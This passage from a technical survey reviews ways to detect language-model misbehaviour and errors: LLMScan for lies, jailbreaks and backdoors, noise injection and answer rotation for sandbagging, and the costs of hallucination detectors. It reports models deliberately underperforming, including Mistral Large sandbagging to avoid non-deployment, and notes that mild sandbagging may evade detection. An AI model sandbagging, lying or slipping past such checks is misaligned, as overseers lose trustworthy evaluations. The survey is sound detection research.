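In one example, Llama 2 7B answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the Roman Republic, and "Paris" when told to lie. A few layers had much larger effects than the rest for the true answer, while the effects were more even for the lie. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a true answer depends on a few layers that hold the relevant knowledge. But a few layers also had much larger effects than the rest when Llama 3.1 8B lied, so the pattern varies between models and each needs its own classifier.

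The scan needs only the first output token, so an operator could block a harmful answer before the model has written it. But the scan ignores the rest of the answer. If a model answers the same prompt with "KRAS G12C" in one sample and "KRAS G12D" in the next, both answers get the same score because both start with "KRAS".

### Results on four kinds of misbehaviour

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on lies, toxic language, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers in a model). They used five question sets for lies, one for toxicity, three jailbreak attacks (AutoDAN, GCG and PAP) and five backdoor attacks (BadNet, CTBA, MTBA, Sleeper and VPI). They ran each of these on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, for a total of 56 tests.

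The average AUROC was above 0.98. It was lowest on backdoors, at 0.97, and ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 across the 20 tests on lies. The table gives averages for the full detector and for versions that use only the token effects or only the layer effects. The figures for the full detector are accuracies, but the paper labels the other two columns only as "performance", so small differences between the columns may not mean much.

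| Misbehaviour | Full detector | Token effects only | Layer effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Backdoors | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Layer effects did better than token effects in 37 of the 56 tests, did worse in 13 and tied in six. However, token effects did better for all four models on the jailbreak attack GCG. Token effects were weakest on toxicity, where they scored 0.61 to 0.74 on the three Llama models. Someone who wants a simpler detector for lies would therefore probably lose little by leaving out the token scan.

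Zhang and colleagues compared LLMScan's lie detection with that of the follow-up-question detector and TTPD, which uses the model's activations without disturbing them. The next table shows each method's average accuracy over the five question sets.

| Model | LLMScan | Follow-up questions | TTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94% | 64% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 74% | 82% |
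| Mistral 7B | 93% | 92% | 90% |

The follow-up questions were more accurate than LLMScan on three of Mistral's five question sets, by three to five percentage points. On that model, then, a method that does not disturb the computation did about as well as LLMScan. The follow-up questions' poor results on the Llama models may partly come from a badly placed threshold, since Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some settings need a different one. Comparing the methods by AUROC would avoid this problem, but the LLMScan paper reports AUROC only for its own method.

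LLMScan beats TTPD most clearly on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the four models. On Llama 2 7B, the extra work of disturbing the model did not improve on reading its activations.

On backdoors, LLMScan's accuracy was about 50 percentage points above the baseline's, but this isn't a fair comparison. The baseline, ONION, is a filter that removes suspicious words from the prompt, and its "accuracy" is the share of attacks that failed after filtering. An attack can succeed after filtering even when a detector could have recognised it.

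The tests also don't include sampling or a judge model as baselines, though these are the output-based methods a user would probably try first. Sampling might do badly at detecting lies, but a judge could be hard to beat because many of the questions ask for well-known facts, such as who developed Windows 95. Without a comparison with these methods, the results can't show that LLMScan is worth its many extra runs.

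### Detecting a lie or detecting the instruction

To produce lies in these tests, Zhang and colleagues put an instruction drawn at random from a list of 16, such as "Give a false answer to the following question", before the question. To get truthful answers, they used the question alone. Thirteen of the 16 instructions contain the word "lie" or "lying", and the other three ask for a false or misleading answer. A simple word search of the prompts could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly without any access to the model.

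LLMScan may be doing something similar indirectly. An added instruction to lie makes the prompt longer and changes which tokens matter most, so it could shift the mean and range of the token effects whether or not the model obeys. It could also affect the layers, which have to process it. Training on such examples does not teach a classifier to distinguish a lie from an instruction to lie.

The same problem affects the other three kinds of misbehaviour. The jailbreak tests compare adversarial prompts with plain requests, and the backdoor tests compare prompts with and without a trigger. For toxicity, the researchers added an instruction to say something toxic, although they labelled the results with a separate toxicity classifier. A detector that scores well on these tests is still useful to an operator who wants to block suspicious prompts, but its scores are weaker evidence that misbehaviour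 produces a recognisable pattern inside the model.

Testing the detectors on new datasets could have helped settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on 70% of one dataset and tested it on the other 30%. Their appendix doesn't report any tests across datasets either. It does extend the lie tests to conversations with several turns, where the AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00, but the prompts in those tests contain even more text about lying, because they include worked examples in which the model reasons that it is supposed to lie.

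A fairer test would keep the prompt as similar as possible in the two groups. Pacchiardi and colleagues told models to lie about one topic and answer truthfully about everything else. The same instruction then precedes both true and false answers, so a detector that recognises only the instruction would do no better than chance. Another good test would use models fine-tuned to lie without an instruction.

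*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) provides some independent evidence that lying uses a model's layers differently from telling the truth. Researchers switched off the feed-forward parts of five neighbouring layers at a time, at a few placeholder tokens near the end of the prompt. When they did this in layers 1 to 15, a model told to lie mostly lost the ability and began to tell the truth. Switching off the same parts had much less effect when the model was told to be truthful. This comparison is better controlled than LLMScan's because both conditions included an instruction. But it doesn't show whether those layers construct the lie or just carry the instruction to lie, and it doesn't test a detector.

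Besides whole tokens and layers, a detector can disturb the positional encodings, the numbers that represent where each token stands in the text. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) alters these encodings and uses the model's response to look for misbehaviour. Any method of this kind also needs matched prompts.

### Noise that raises a test score

Noise can also help to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Liu and colleagues added noise to activations and checked whether individual answers changed. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added it to the weights and checked whether the score on a whole test went up. Random noise should almost never make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging. If it is, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before destroying the underlying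 ability.

1. The program runs the model on a test with known answers and records the score $b$.
2. It adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and runs the test again.
3. It increases $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above that level, the models in the study became incoherent.
4. It repeats the whole series five times with new random numbers and takes the highest score $m$.
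5. It calculates the improvement ratio, $\phi = m/b$.

A model that scores 30% without noise and at best 60% with it has a ratio of 2. Honest models also tend to get ratios slightly above 1, because the best of about 500 scores will usually beat the score without noise by luck.

The researchers compared normal models with models that underperformed for one of three reasons. Most were told to do badly. Others were password-locked, meaning fine-tuned to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. One model, Mistral Large, was told to do its best but came across a note that discouraged it. The table gives some of the ratios.

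| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Normal | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

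Across all the tests, the ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for the normal models and between 1.18 and 10.29 for the sandbagging ones. The largest ratios reflect a low starting score as much as the effect of the noise. A rise from 7% to 72% gives a ratio of 10.29, but a model that sandbags only slightly, for example by scoring 70% instead of 80%, would reach only 1.14 if it recovered its full ability. Mild sandbagging could therefore fall within the normal range.

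Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to label a model from its ratio alone, testing it each time on a model left out of training. It was 96% accurate with five series of noise and 85% with one. Because the prompts for normal and sandbagging models differed here too, they ran a control on Llama 3 8B that changed only one number, the maximum percentage of answers the model was supposed to get right. Noise still clearly improved performance whenever that number was below 70.

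The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told the model to do badly. The note claimed that the model would not go into use if it scored above 5% on arithmetic. The model then solved two thirds of 30 problems, and it sometimes explained in its written reasoning that it was giving a wrong answer on purpose. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if noise had left the chance of solving each problem at two thirds, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 attempts. But the behaviour was fragile even without noise, and the model went back to doing its best when the researchers removed a phrase in the prompt about the answers being monitored.

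This method needs a set of questions with known answers to calculate the ratio, so it can assess a model but can't show whether a particular answer to a user is deliberately bad. The operator must also be able to change the weights, but doesn't need to be able to read them. On harder tasks, noise might damage a delicate ability before it stops the sandbagging, and Tice and colleagues list coding as something still to test.

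*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported that noise was unreliable and did not separate sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation (the average ratios were 1.09 and 1.04). In under-elicitation, a model scores below its ability for innocent reasons, such as a poor prompt. A score that rises under noise is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove intent, and a score that stays flat doesn't rule out sandbagging.

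### Rotating the answer options

Someone without access to the weights can disturb the test questions instead. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that Llama 3 8B favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform. That preference might have come from how the test arranged its options, so Cacioli shifted each question's ten options by a random number of places and asked the 2,000 questions again.

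The model preferred option E regardless of its content. It chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after the rotation moved every answer to a different position. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. Without the instruction to underperform, its accuracy was 38%.

An uneven spread of choices over the ten answer positions can be a warning sign of sandbagging. Cacioli measures the spread by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the chosen positions divided by its maximum, $\log_2 10$ for ten options. A model that chooses every position equally often scores 1. Llama 3 8B scored 0.97 when answering honestly and 0.68 when sandbagging. Calculating the score requires only the chosen letters, not the model's weights or token probabilities.

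The pattern is visible only over many questions. The model chose the same letter before and after the rotation on 37% of them, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed preference. The evidence comes from a single model, because the other two, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, hardly lowered their scores when told to. Nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts narrow the spread of choices in an honest model. The measure would also miss a model that picks wrong answers by their content, as Cacioli thinks more capable models may do.

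## What each method costs, and how they compare at the same budget

LLMScan runs the model again for every prompt token and every layer, and measuring a causal robustness margin can take up to 100 extra runs. The time and money these runs take depend on whether the model is reading existing text or writing new text. It can read all the tokens in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it writes, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Reading and writing take roughly the same arithmetic per token, but writing takes much longer, and providers usually charge more for it.

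It therefore makes sense to count tokens read and tokens written separately, and to include any set-up work, such as marking answers right or wrong.

### Formulas and a worked case

Let $p$ and $a$ be the lengths of the prompt and answer in tokens, $k$ the number of extra samples, $L$ the number of layers and $m$ the causal robustness margin. The table shows the extra computation each method needs after the original answer has been generated. The last two columns assume ten samples, answers of 200 tokens and a model with 32 layers. The figures exclude short instructions and comparing answers.

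| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Read / written, $p = 40$ | Read / written, $p = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, token entropy or probe | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0 | about 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| P(True) | $p + a$ | 1 | 240 / 1 | 1,200 / 1 |
| Resampling | 0 | $ka$ | 0 / 2,000 | 0 / 2,000 |
| Rewording the whole prompt | $kp$ | $kp + ka$ | 400 / 2,400 | 10,000 / 12,000 |
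| SHINE, ten noisy runs | $10(p + a)$ | 0 | 2,400 / 0 | 12,000 / 0 |
| LLMScan | $p(p + L)$ | 0 | 2,880 / 0 | 1,032,000 / 0 |
| Robustness margin of 0.05 | about 0 | $200ma$ | 0 / 2,000 | 0 / 2,000 |
| Robustness margin of 0.15 | about 0 | $200ma$ | 0 / 6,000 | 0 / 6,000 |

LLMScan needs 72 passes for a 40-token prompt, 40 for the tokens and 32 for the layers. Each pass covers the whole prompt, so the model processes 2,880 tokens in total. It generates no text, because one pass over the prompt already yields the attention scores and the logit that the scan compares. A longer prompt requires more passes and makes each one longer, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The scan takes about as much arithmetic as ten samples when the prompt has 31 tokens, and about 500 times as much as ten samples when it has 1,000.

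On short prompts, however, the scan takes much less time than its token count suggests. A pass over 40 tokens takes barely longer than a pass over one, because the processor spends most of the time fetching the model's weights from memory. Zhang and colleagues timed LLMScan and other detectors on 100 prompts averaging 30 tokens. The table gives the seconds per prompt. RepE only reads the model's activations.

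| Model | Writing the answer | LLMScan | Follow-up questions | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.07 | 3.82 | 6.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.68 | 7.73 | 13.24 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.37 | 3.31 | 7.53 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.54 | 3.40 | 8.24 | 0.05 |

So the scan takes about as long as the answer, and an operator with spare hardware can run both at the same time. But the token part took 0.04 seconds per token. At that speed, a 1,000-token prompt would take 40 seconds, and the longer passes would add to this.

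RepE is the more useful comparison when the compute budget is tight. Across the jailbreak and toxicity tests, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 97% for LLMScan, and took less than a sixtieth of the time. The exception was one jailbreak attack on Llama 3.1 8B, where RepE was only 70% accurate and LLMScan was 99% accurate.

### Why resampling can reuse a stored prompt

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A program can therefore store the prompt's activations and reuse them for every new answer, so sampling ten answers to one question requires processing the prompt only once.

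Rewording usually changes a word near the start of the prompt, and the program then has to process everything from that word onwards again. How much it reprocesses depends on the order of the text. If a prompt consists of a 960-token document followed by a 40-token question, ten rewordings of the question require the program to read only 400 new tokens, compared with 10,000 if the question comes first. Some commercial providers also store prompts and charge less for text they have already processed, but generally only when the beginning of the prompt is identical.

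Methods that disturb the model's internals can reuse some results too. Replacing the last token of a prompt doesn't change the results for earlier tokens, and skipping layer 20 doesn't change those of the first 19 layers. An LLMScan program that reused these results would need about half the arithmetic, equivalent to processing 1,440 tokens instead of 2,880 in the short case and 516,000 instead of 1,032,000 in the long one. Noise injection generates as many tokens as resampling. If the noise also affects the prompt, the program must reprocess the prompt for each sample, but only in the noisy layers, by default the top 13 of 32.

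The follow-up-question detector could gain even more, because all 48 questions follow the same conversation. A program that stores the conversation has to process only each new question. With a prompt of 40 tokens, an answer of 200 and ten tokens per question, that makes 480 tokens, compared with 12,000 without storage. The detector's slow times in the table may therefore be partly due to how the program ran it.

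### The robustness sweep costs most on sound answers

The sweep that Komanduri and colleagues use tries two directions at every step of 0.01, so an answer with a margin of $m$ takes about $2m/0.01$ runs. A margin of 0.05 takes 10 runs, a margin of 0.15 takes 30, and an answer that never changes takes all 100. Most of the running time therefore goes to stable answers, which need the least attention.

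For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the average margins correspond to about 9 runs for a wrong answer and 30 for a right one. If the model were right 70% of the time, the sweep would average 24 runs per question, and a more accurate model would raise that average. On these questions, self-consistency with ten answers detected errors better than the sweep did, as did token entropy, which needs no extra runs.

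The answers on TriviaQA are only a few words long, so 24 runs generate perhaps 120 tokens and use little compute in absolute terms. Longer answers take more because every run generates a complete new answer, which must then be compared with the original. On TruthfulQA, Komanduri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the comparison, which is four times as large as the Llama model under test. They acknowledge that the sweep can require a lot of compute and say they aimed for interpretability rather than efficiency.

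The sweep needs far fewer runs if the user only wants to know whether an answer's margin is 0.05 or less. The program can then stop at 0.05, which limits the sweep to ten runs. If the exact margin matters, the program can try the middle of the range first and keep halving it, which takes at most six runs in each direction, or 12 in total. Halving assumes that an answer that changes under a weak push stays changed under every stronger one, which may not always be true.

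### The price of a judge

A judge reads the question, the answer and its instructions, and writes a verdict. With prices per million tokens of $c_{\text{in}}$ for reading and $c_{\text{out}}$ for writing, one verdict costs

$$\frac{c_{\text{in}}\,(p + a + i) + c_{\text{out}}\,v}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

where $i$ is the length of the instructions and $v$ the length of the verdict. Prices change often and differ widely between models, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that reading costs $2 per million tokens and writing $10, that the instructions take 150 tokens, and that the verdict is a label of 5 tokens. For the question of 40 tokens, a thousand verdicts cost $0.83. Ten extra samples for each of a thousand questions cost $20 at the same prices, which is 24 times as much.

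The advantage shrinks quickly if the judge reasons before it decides. A thousand verdicts cost $5.83 with 500 tokens of reasoning each, and as much as the samples with about 1,900 tokens. Source text adds less to the cost because the judge only reads it. Adding 1,000 tokens of it to every prompt raises the price by $2 per thousand verdicts. A user could therefore pay for a much stronger judge than the model being checked, as long as the verdicts stay short.

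Grouping the sampled answers also takes computation, which is easy to overlook because a small model does it. In Li and colleagues' procedure, each new answer needs two entailment checks for every existing group. Ten samples need 18 checks if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. With 200-token answers, each check reads 400 tokens, for a total of 7,200 to 36,000. If the entailment model is a twentieth of the size of the main model, reading 36,000 tokens takes as much arithmetic as reading 1,800 with the main model, nearly as much as generating the samples. Scores that use every pair of answers always need 90 checks.

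### Set-up work

Semantic entropy needs almost no preparation. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, works on stored samples without any training. It weights the samples by their likelihoods, or equally if the likelihoods are missing. Several detectors can use the same stored samples, so once these have been generated, trying a different score takes little more computation than comparing them.

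Probes and LLMScan need labelled examples before they can score answers. Suppose 500 labels cost $1 each. At the prices above, ten samples per question also cost $500 after 25,000 questions, so a probe is cheaper only beyond that point. A user who changes models every few months may never reach it, because each new model needs a new probe and probably new labels. Noise injection needs labelled questions to choose the strength of the noise, and it also has to generate all its samples.

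The noise test for sandbagging does nearly all its computation during set-up. It repeats a whole test about 500 times, which takes 100 million tokens for 1,000 questions with 200-token answers. But it assesses the model only once and adds no computation to later answers.

### Black-box methods with five samples each

The comparison by Wang and Zhang comes closest to testing how well the methods work at a fixed budget. They ran 24 black-box methods on four models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Sampling methods used five answers per question, generated at a temperature of 1. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, which reword the question, used one answer to the original and one to each of four rewordings. GPT-5.1 graded the answers against reference answers for three of the datasets. For the fourth, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a program compared the chosen option with the correct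 one.

The table gives the AUROC on each model, averaged over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and the overall averages. "Probabilities" means verbalised confidence in several candidate answers, where the confidence values must add up to 1.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Average AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, one answer | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
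| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| SPUQ | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| SteerConf | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Probabilities, five answers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

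SPUQ beats semantic entropy by 0.015 on average, but nearly nine tenths of that lead comes from GPT-5-mini, and the two methods score almost the same across the other three models. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in many different ways, which could cause errors in methods that measure agreement between answers.

SPUQ's lead over semantic entropy also can't be confidently attributed to rewording, because SPUQ compares the other answers with the original one, whereas semantic entropy measures the spread of all the samples. SelfCheckGPT also compares the samples with the main answer, and it did slightly better than SPUQ without any rewording. SPUQ also uses more model calls than the competing methods because it needs an extra one to write the paraphrases.

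In Wang and Zhang's comparison, Inv-Entropy ranked answers slightly worse than semantic entropy, a much weaker result than Song and colleagues reported for their own method. Song and colleagues used nine paraphrases and repeated answers to each, while Wang and Zhang used four paraphrases and one answer to each wording, so the method may need a larger budget. Inv-Entropy had the lowest calibration error of the eleven sampling methods, at 0.12, but this figure deserves less weight than the AUROC. Several of these methods produce scores that aren't probabilities, so Wang and Zhang had to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, and the error partly reflects that conversion.

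A single answer with probabilities, the first row of the table, is probably the most efficient method. It ranked answers about as well as SPUQ did with five wordings, and its calibration was just as good. With five calls, repeating that same request five times works better. It had the best calibration of all and almost matched SteerConf's AUROC. The five runs also supply the answer, whereas most sampling methods in the comparison scored an answer from a separate run. The answers chosen from the five were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for those from the separate run.

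SteerConf's narrow lead comes from its results on the two Qwen models. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, five ordinary requests for probabilities did better by 0.01 to 0.02. BSDetector, another hybrid, had an average AUROC of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.17, so combining the agreement between responses with the model's opinion of its own answer does not always help.

Using more compute doesn't reliably help either. In Collab, five agents with different roles propose answers and five more discuss them, so it needs at least ten calls. Its AUROC was 0.79, lower than that of asking for probabilities five times. According to Wang and Zhang, agents in the minority may switch to the majority's answer even when it is wrong. ArgLLMs, which builds a tree of arguments for and against the answer, had an AUROC of only 0.72.

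Extra samples also help some methods more than others. When Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples on Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with each increase, while that of verbalised confidence fluctuated. More samples can harm calibration when the model is nearly always right. When GPT-5-mini stated its confidence as a single number on CoQA, its calibration error rose from 0.01 with one answer to 0.11 with five, because a few stray samples lowered the confidence in correct answers.

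That case also shows how few errors some of these figures are based on. GPT-5-mini got only about 28 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong when it gave probabilities, so the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. On the other two datasets, five requests did better than one request for probabilities with that model. One request looks better in the table only because of the CoQA result.

On TruthfulQA, where the options are known, methods built for multiple choice did best. T3 has the model argue for every option in turn and then compare the arguments. UF replaces the model's chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and tests whether the model still returns to it. Both had an AUROC of 0.86. Asking for probabilities five times scored 0.84, and asking five times for two candidates with numbers scored 0.85, so most users would gain little from the more elaborate methods. SteerConf scored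 only 0.77, still well above semantic entropy. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy weren't part of this test.

None of the 24 methods reads or perturbs a model's internals. A similar test of noise injection, probes and token entropy against five requests for probabilities would be valuable, because methods that need white-box access have mostly been compared with semantic entropy, which these results suggest is not a strong baseline.

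### Adaptive sampling

Drawing ten samples for every question is wasteful when the first few are enough to make the decision. An adaptive program draws samples in stages and stops when more would be unlikely to change the decision.

A program can skip some samples without changing its decisions. Suppose it accepts an answer if at least eight of ten samples agree with it. It can stop as soon as eight agree or three disagree, since the remaining samples can't alter the outcome. It then takes eight samples to check an answer that every sample repeats, and 5.8 on average for an answer that half of the samples repeat. This rule saves least on stable answers, which are the majority in a good model.

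To save more, the program has to stop early on agreement as well. It could draw three samples, stop if they all agree and otherwise draw seven more. If 70% of questions stop at three, the average is

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.1$$

samples, or 1,020 written tokens instead of 2,000. In exchange, the program misses some disagreement. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9, three samples will all repeat it 73% of the time, while ten will do so only 35% of the time. Fully consistent errors are no extra loss, because no number of samples would have exposed them.

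*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a more principled basis for such a rule. The usual formula for semantic entropy gives 0 bits whether two samples agree or ten do, although ten are much stronger evidence. The paper instead uses the samples drawn so far to calculate a probability distribution for the true entropy, with a mean and a variance. The simplest version assumes that the number of possible meanings is known, while a fuller version estimates it as well.

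For example, if an answer can have two meanings and every split between them is equally likely before sampling, the mean entropy is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.66 after two samples that agree, 0.50 after five and 0.36 after ten, but rises to 0.84 if the first two disagree. A program could stop sampling when the variance is small enough, or when the mean is so far from the alarm threshold that another sample is unlikely to move it across.

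Each stage also adds delay. A graphics processor can generate ten samples in parallel in little more time than one, but an adaptive program has to wait for each stage to finish before deciding whether to continue. A few large stages are therefore usually more practical than a decision after every sample. For example, drawing three samples at once and then seven more involves only two waits.

### Cascades

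A cascade applies the same idea to different detectors. A cheap one scores every answer, and a more expensive one sees only the answers that the first couldn't decide. If the cheap detector costs $c_1$ per answer, the expensive one $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

For example, a program might request one answer with probabilities for each of 1,000 questions and then request four more only for the 300 with middling confidence. At 200 tokens per answer, the model generates 440,000 tokens, 56% fewer than the 1,000,000 needed to answer every question five times. The second detector could also be a judge with access to documents. Wang and Zhang also mention sending uncertain questions to a stronger model or a human expert, which replaces the answer instead of only checking it.

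When a method needs the most runs on good answers, as the robustness sweep does, skipping those answers can reduce the total runs by more than the share of answers skipped. Suppose token entropy, which needs no extra runs, clears 60% of the answers. If those answers would have taken 30 runs each and the rest take 12, the average falls from 22.8 runs per question to 4.8, a saving of 79%.

A cascade's weakness is that its later detectors never receive the answers that the first one accepts. If the first detector accepts 600 answers and 3% of them are wrong, 18 errors go undetected, however good the second detector is. These errors are especially likely to include consistent ones when the first detector relies on agreement, as in Xue and colleagues' scheme for deciding when to call a verifier.

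Operators can track this loss by sending a random share of the accepted answers to the expensive detector. Checking 5% of 10,000 accepted answers would cover 500 of them, including about 15 of the 300 errors. That corrects very few errors, but it provides a running estimate of the error rate and a warning if it rises, for instance after the provider changes the model. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the expensive detector, so people should label some of the same answers too.

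## Matching the detector to the task and testing it

Most published comparisons of detectors use short factual questions, where each response is a single answer that can be checked against a reference. On other tasks, someone first has to decide what the detector should score, such as a whole program or each function, a whole report or each claim in it, or an agent's final answer or each step that led to it. This choice affects which methods apply and how much evidence supports them.

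### Short answers and written reasoning

A short factual answer is treated as a single unit, and most methods in both families apply to it. For arithmetic and other multi-step problems, the unit is usually the final result, because answer keys rarely cover the intermediate steps. Whether the model gives that result at once or writes out its reasoning first makes a large difference to the detectors.

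In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. They ran 16 of them on bare answers and added five designed for written reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 4B, first with a bare answer and then with reasoning. Deg is one minus the average similarity between sampled answers.

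| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.85 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.86 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| Deg | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.55 → 0.90 | 0.46 → 0.53 |
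| BSDetector | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.37 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.45 |

On TriviaQA, output probability and P(True) work best when the model gives only an answer, but agreement between samples works much better than either when the model writes out its reasoning. Output probability likely becomes less reliable because it then covers many tokens that reflect only the choice of wording. A user who turns reasoning on may therefore need a different detector for the same model and questions.

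The GSM8K figures are harder to interpret because accuracy changed so much. Judging by the precision figures for most methods, Qwen3 4B got only about 4% of the problems right without reasoning, so there were few right answers to tell apart from the wrong ones. With reasoning, it got about 83% right. Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved "ranking" on GSM8K by 33% on average, but their average can be misleading because it combines AUROC with two measures that rise whenever more answers are right. For Ecc, another agreement score, AUROC fell from 0.47 to 0.23 with reasoning, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.04 to 0.76.

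Deg and the closely related EigV ranked first overall on bare answers, averaged over seven measures and the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Deg is therefore a sensible baseline, but SelfCheckGPT and BSDetector both beat it on GSM8K with reasoning, for Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. Semantic entropy did much worse than all three there, perhaps because it works poorly on longer texts. The study's one large model, DeepSeek-V3, gave only bare answers, so the results with reasoning come from models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

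The paper classifies none of the 21 methods as targeting uncertainty in the prompt or the weights, so its results can't show how noise injection, which gained most on GSM8K, would compare with Deg or BSDetector on the same problems.

### Code

The usual unit for code is a whole program, which counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Detectors are useful for code that has no tests, because running tests is better than any detector where they exist.

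None of the scores in the table works reliably on HumanEval. Deg had an AUROC of 0.61 on both Llama 3.2 models with bare answers, 0.48 on Qwen3 4B and 0.41 on DeepSeek-V3. P(True) reached 0.70 on Qwen3 1.7B but only 0.36 on the smallest Llama model. The error margins are about 0.05 because there are so few problems, so small differences mean little. But a score that is useful on one model and worse than chance on another isn't safe to adopt without testing.

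Comparing the programs as text is a likely weak point, because two programs can do the same thing with different variable names and loops, and a single changed character can break a program while leaving its text almost identical. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs should avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.8 on the same benchmark, both with self-consistency and with C3, their method of adding neutral sentences to the prompt. They used different models and at least 30 answers per problem, so the gap may have several causes.

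### Long texts and single claims

For a long text, it is useful to check each claim separately. This requires splitting the text into claims first. If a language model does the splitting, it uses about as much computation as writing the text did.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a simple program that starts a new claim at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "the" or "of", and treats several of these in a row as one boundary. This takes 0.2% of the time the model needs to generate the text. The paper applies the program to answers in English, French, Spanish and German from four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 20,751 labelled claims. About 60% of the answers contained at least one wrong claim.

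| Score | AUROC | Extra time, relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.5% |

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. It takes the most likely alternatives to each token and uses an entailment model to set aside those that wouldn't change the meaning. SAR also uses an entailment model, but to give more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. The gain over plain token entropy is small, and the total running time is more than twice as long.

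CCP caught 48% of the wrong claims when its threshold was set for a 10% false-alarm rate, and 23.5% when the threshold was set so that 80% of its flags were correct. If false alarms were independent, a 10% rate per claim would produce at least one false alarm in 88% of texts with 20 true claims.

Detection was weaker outside English, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to the entailment models. German answers were also more likely to contain a wrong claim (69%, compared with 56% in English). Anyone checking answers in several languages should therefore measure misses and false alarms separately for each language.

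The benchmark is easier than real long texts. Its answers averaged only about 25 tokens, so it tests how well a detector scores claims but gives little evidence of how it would perform on an essay. Dentan and colleagues also kept an answer only if two judge models agreed on every claim in it. By their counts, the answers they dropped had about 8.5 claims each, twice as many as those they kept.

MUCH includes neither sampling nor perturbation. Wu and colleagues tested both on long factual answers, where C3 was hardly better than self-consistency.

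### Answers based on supplied documents

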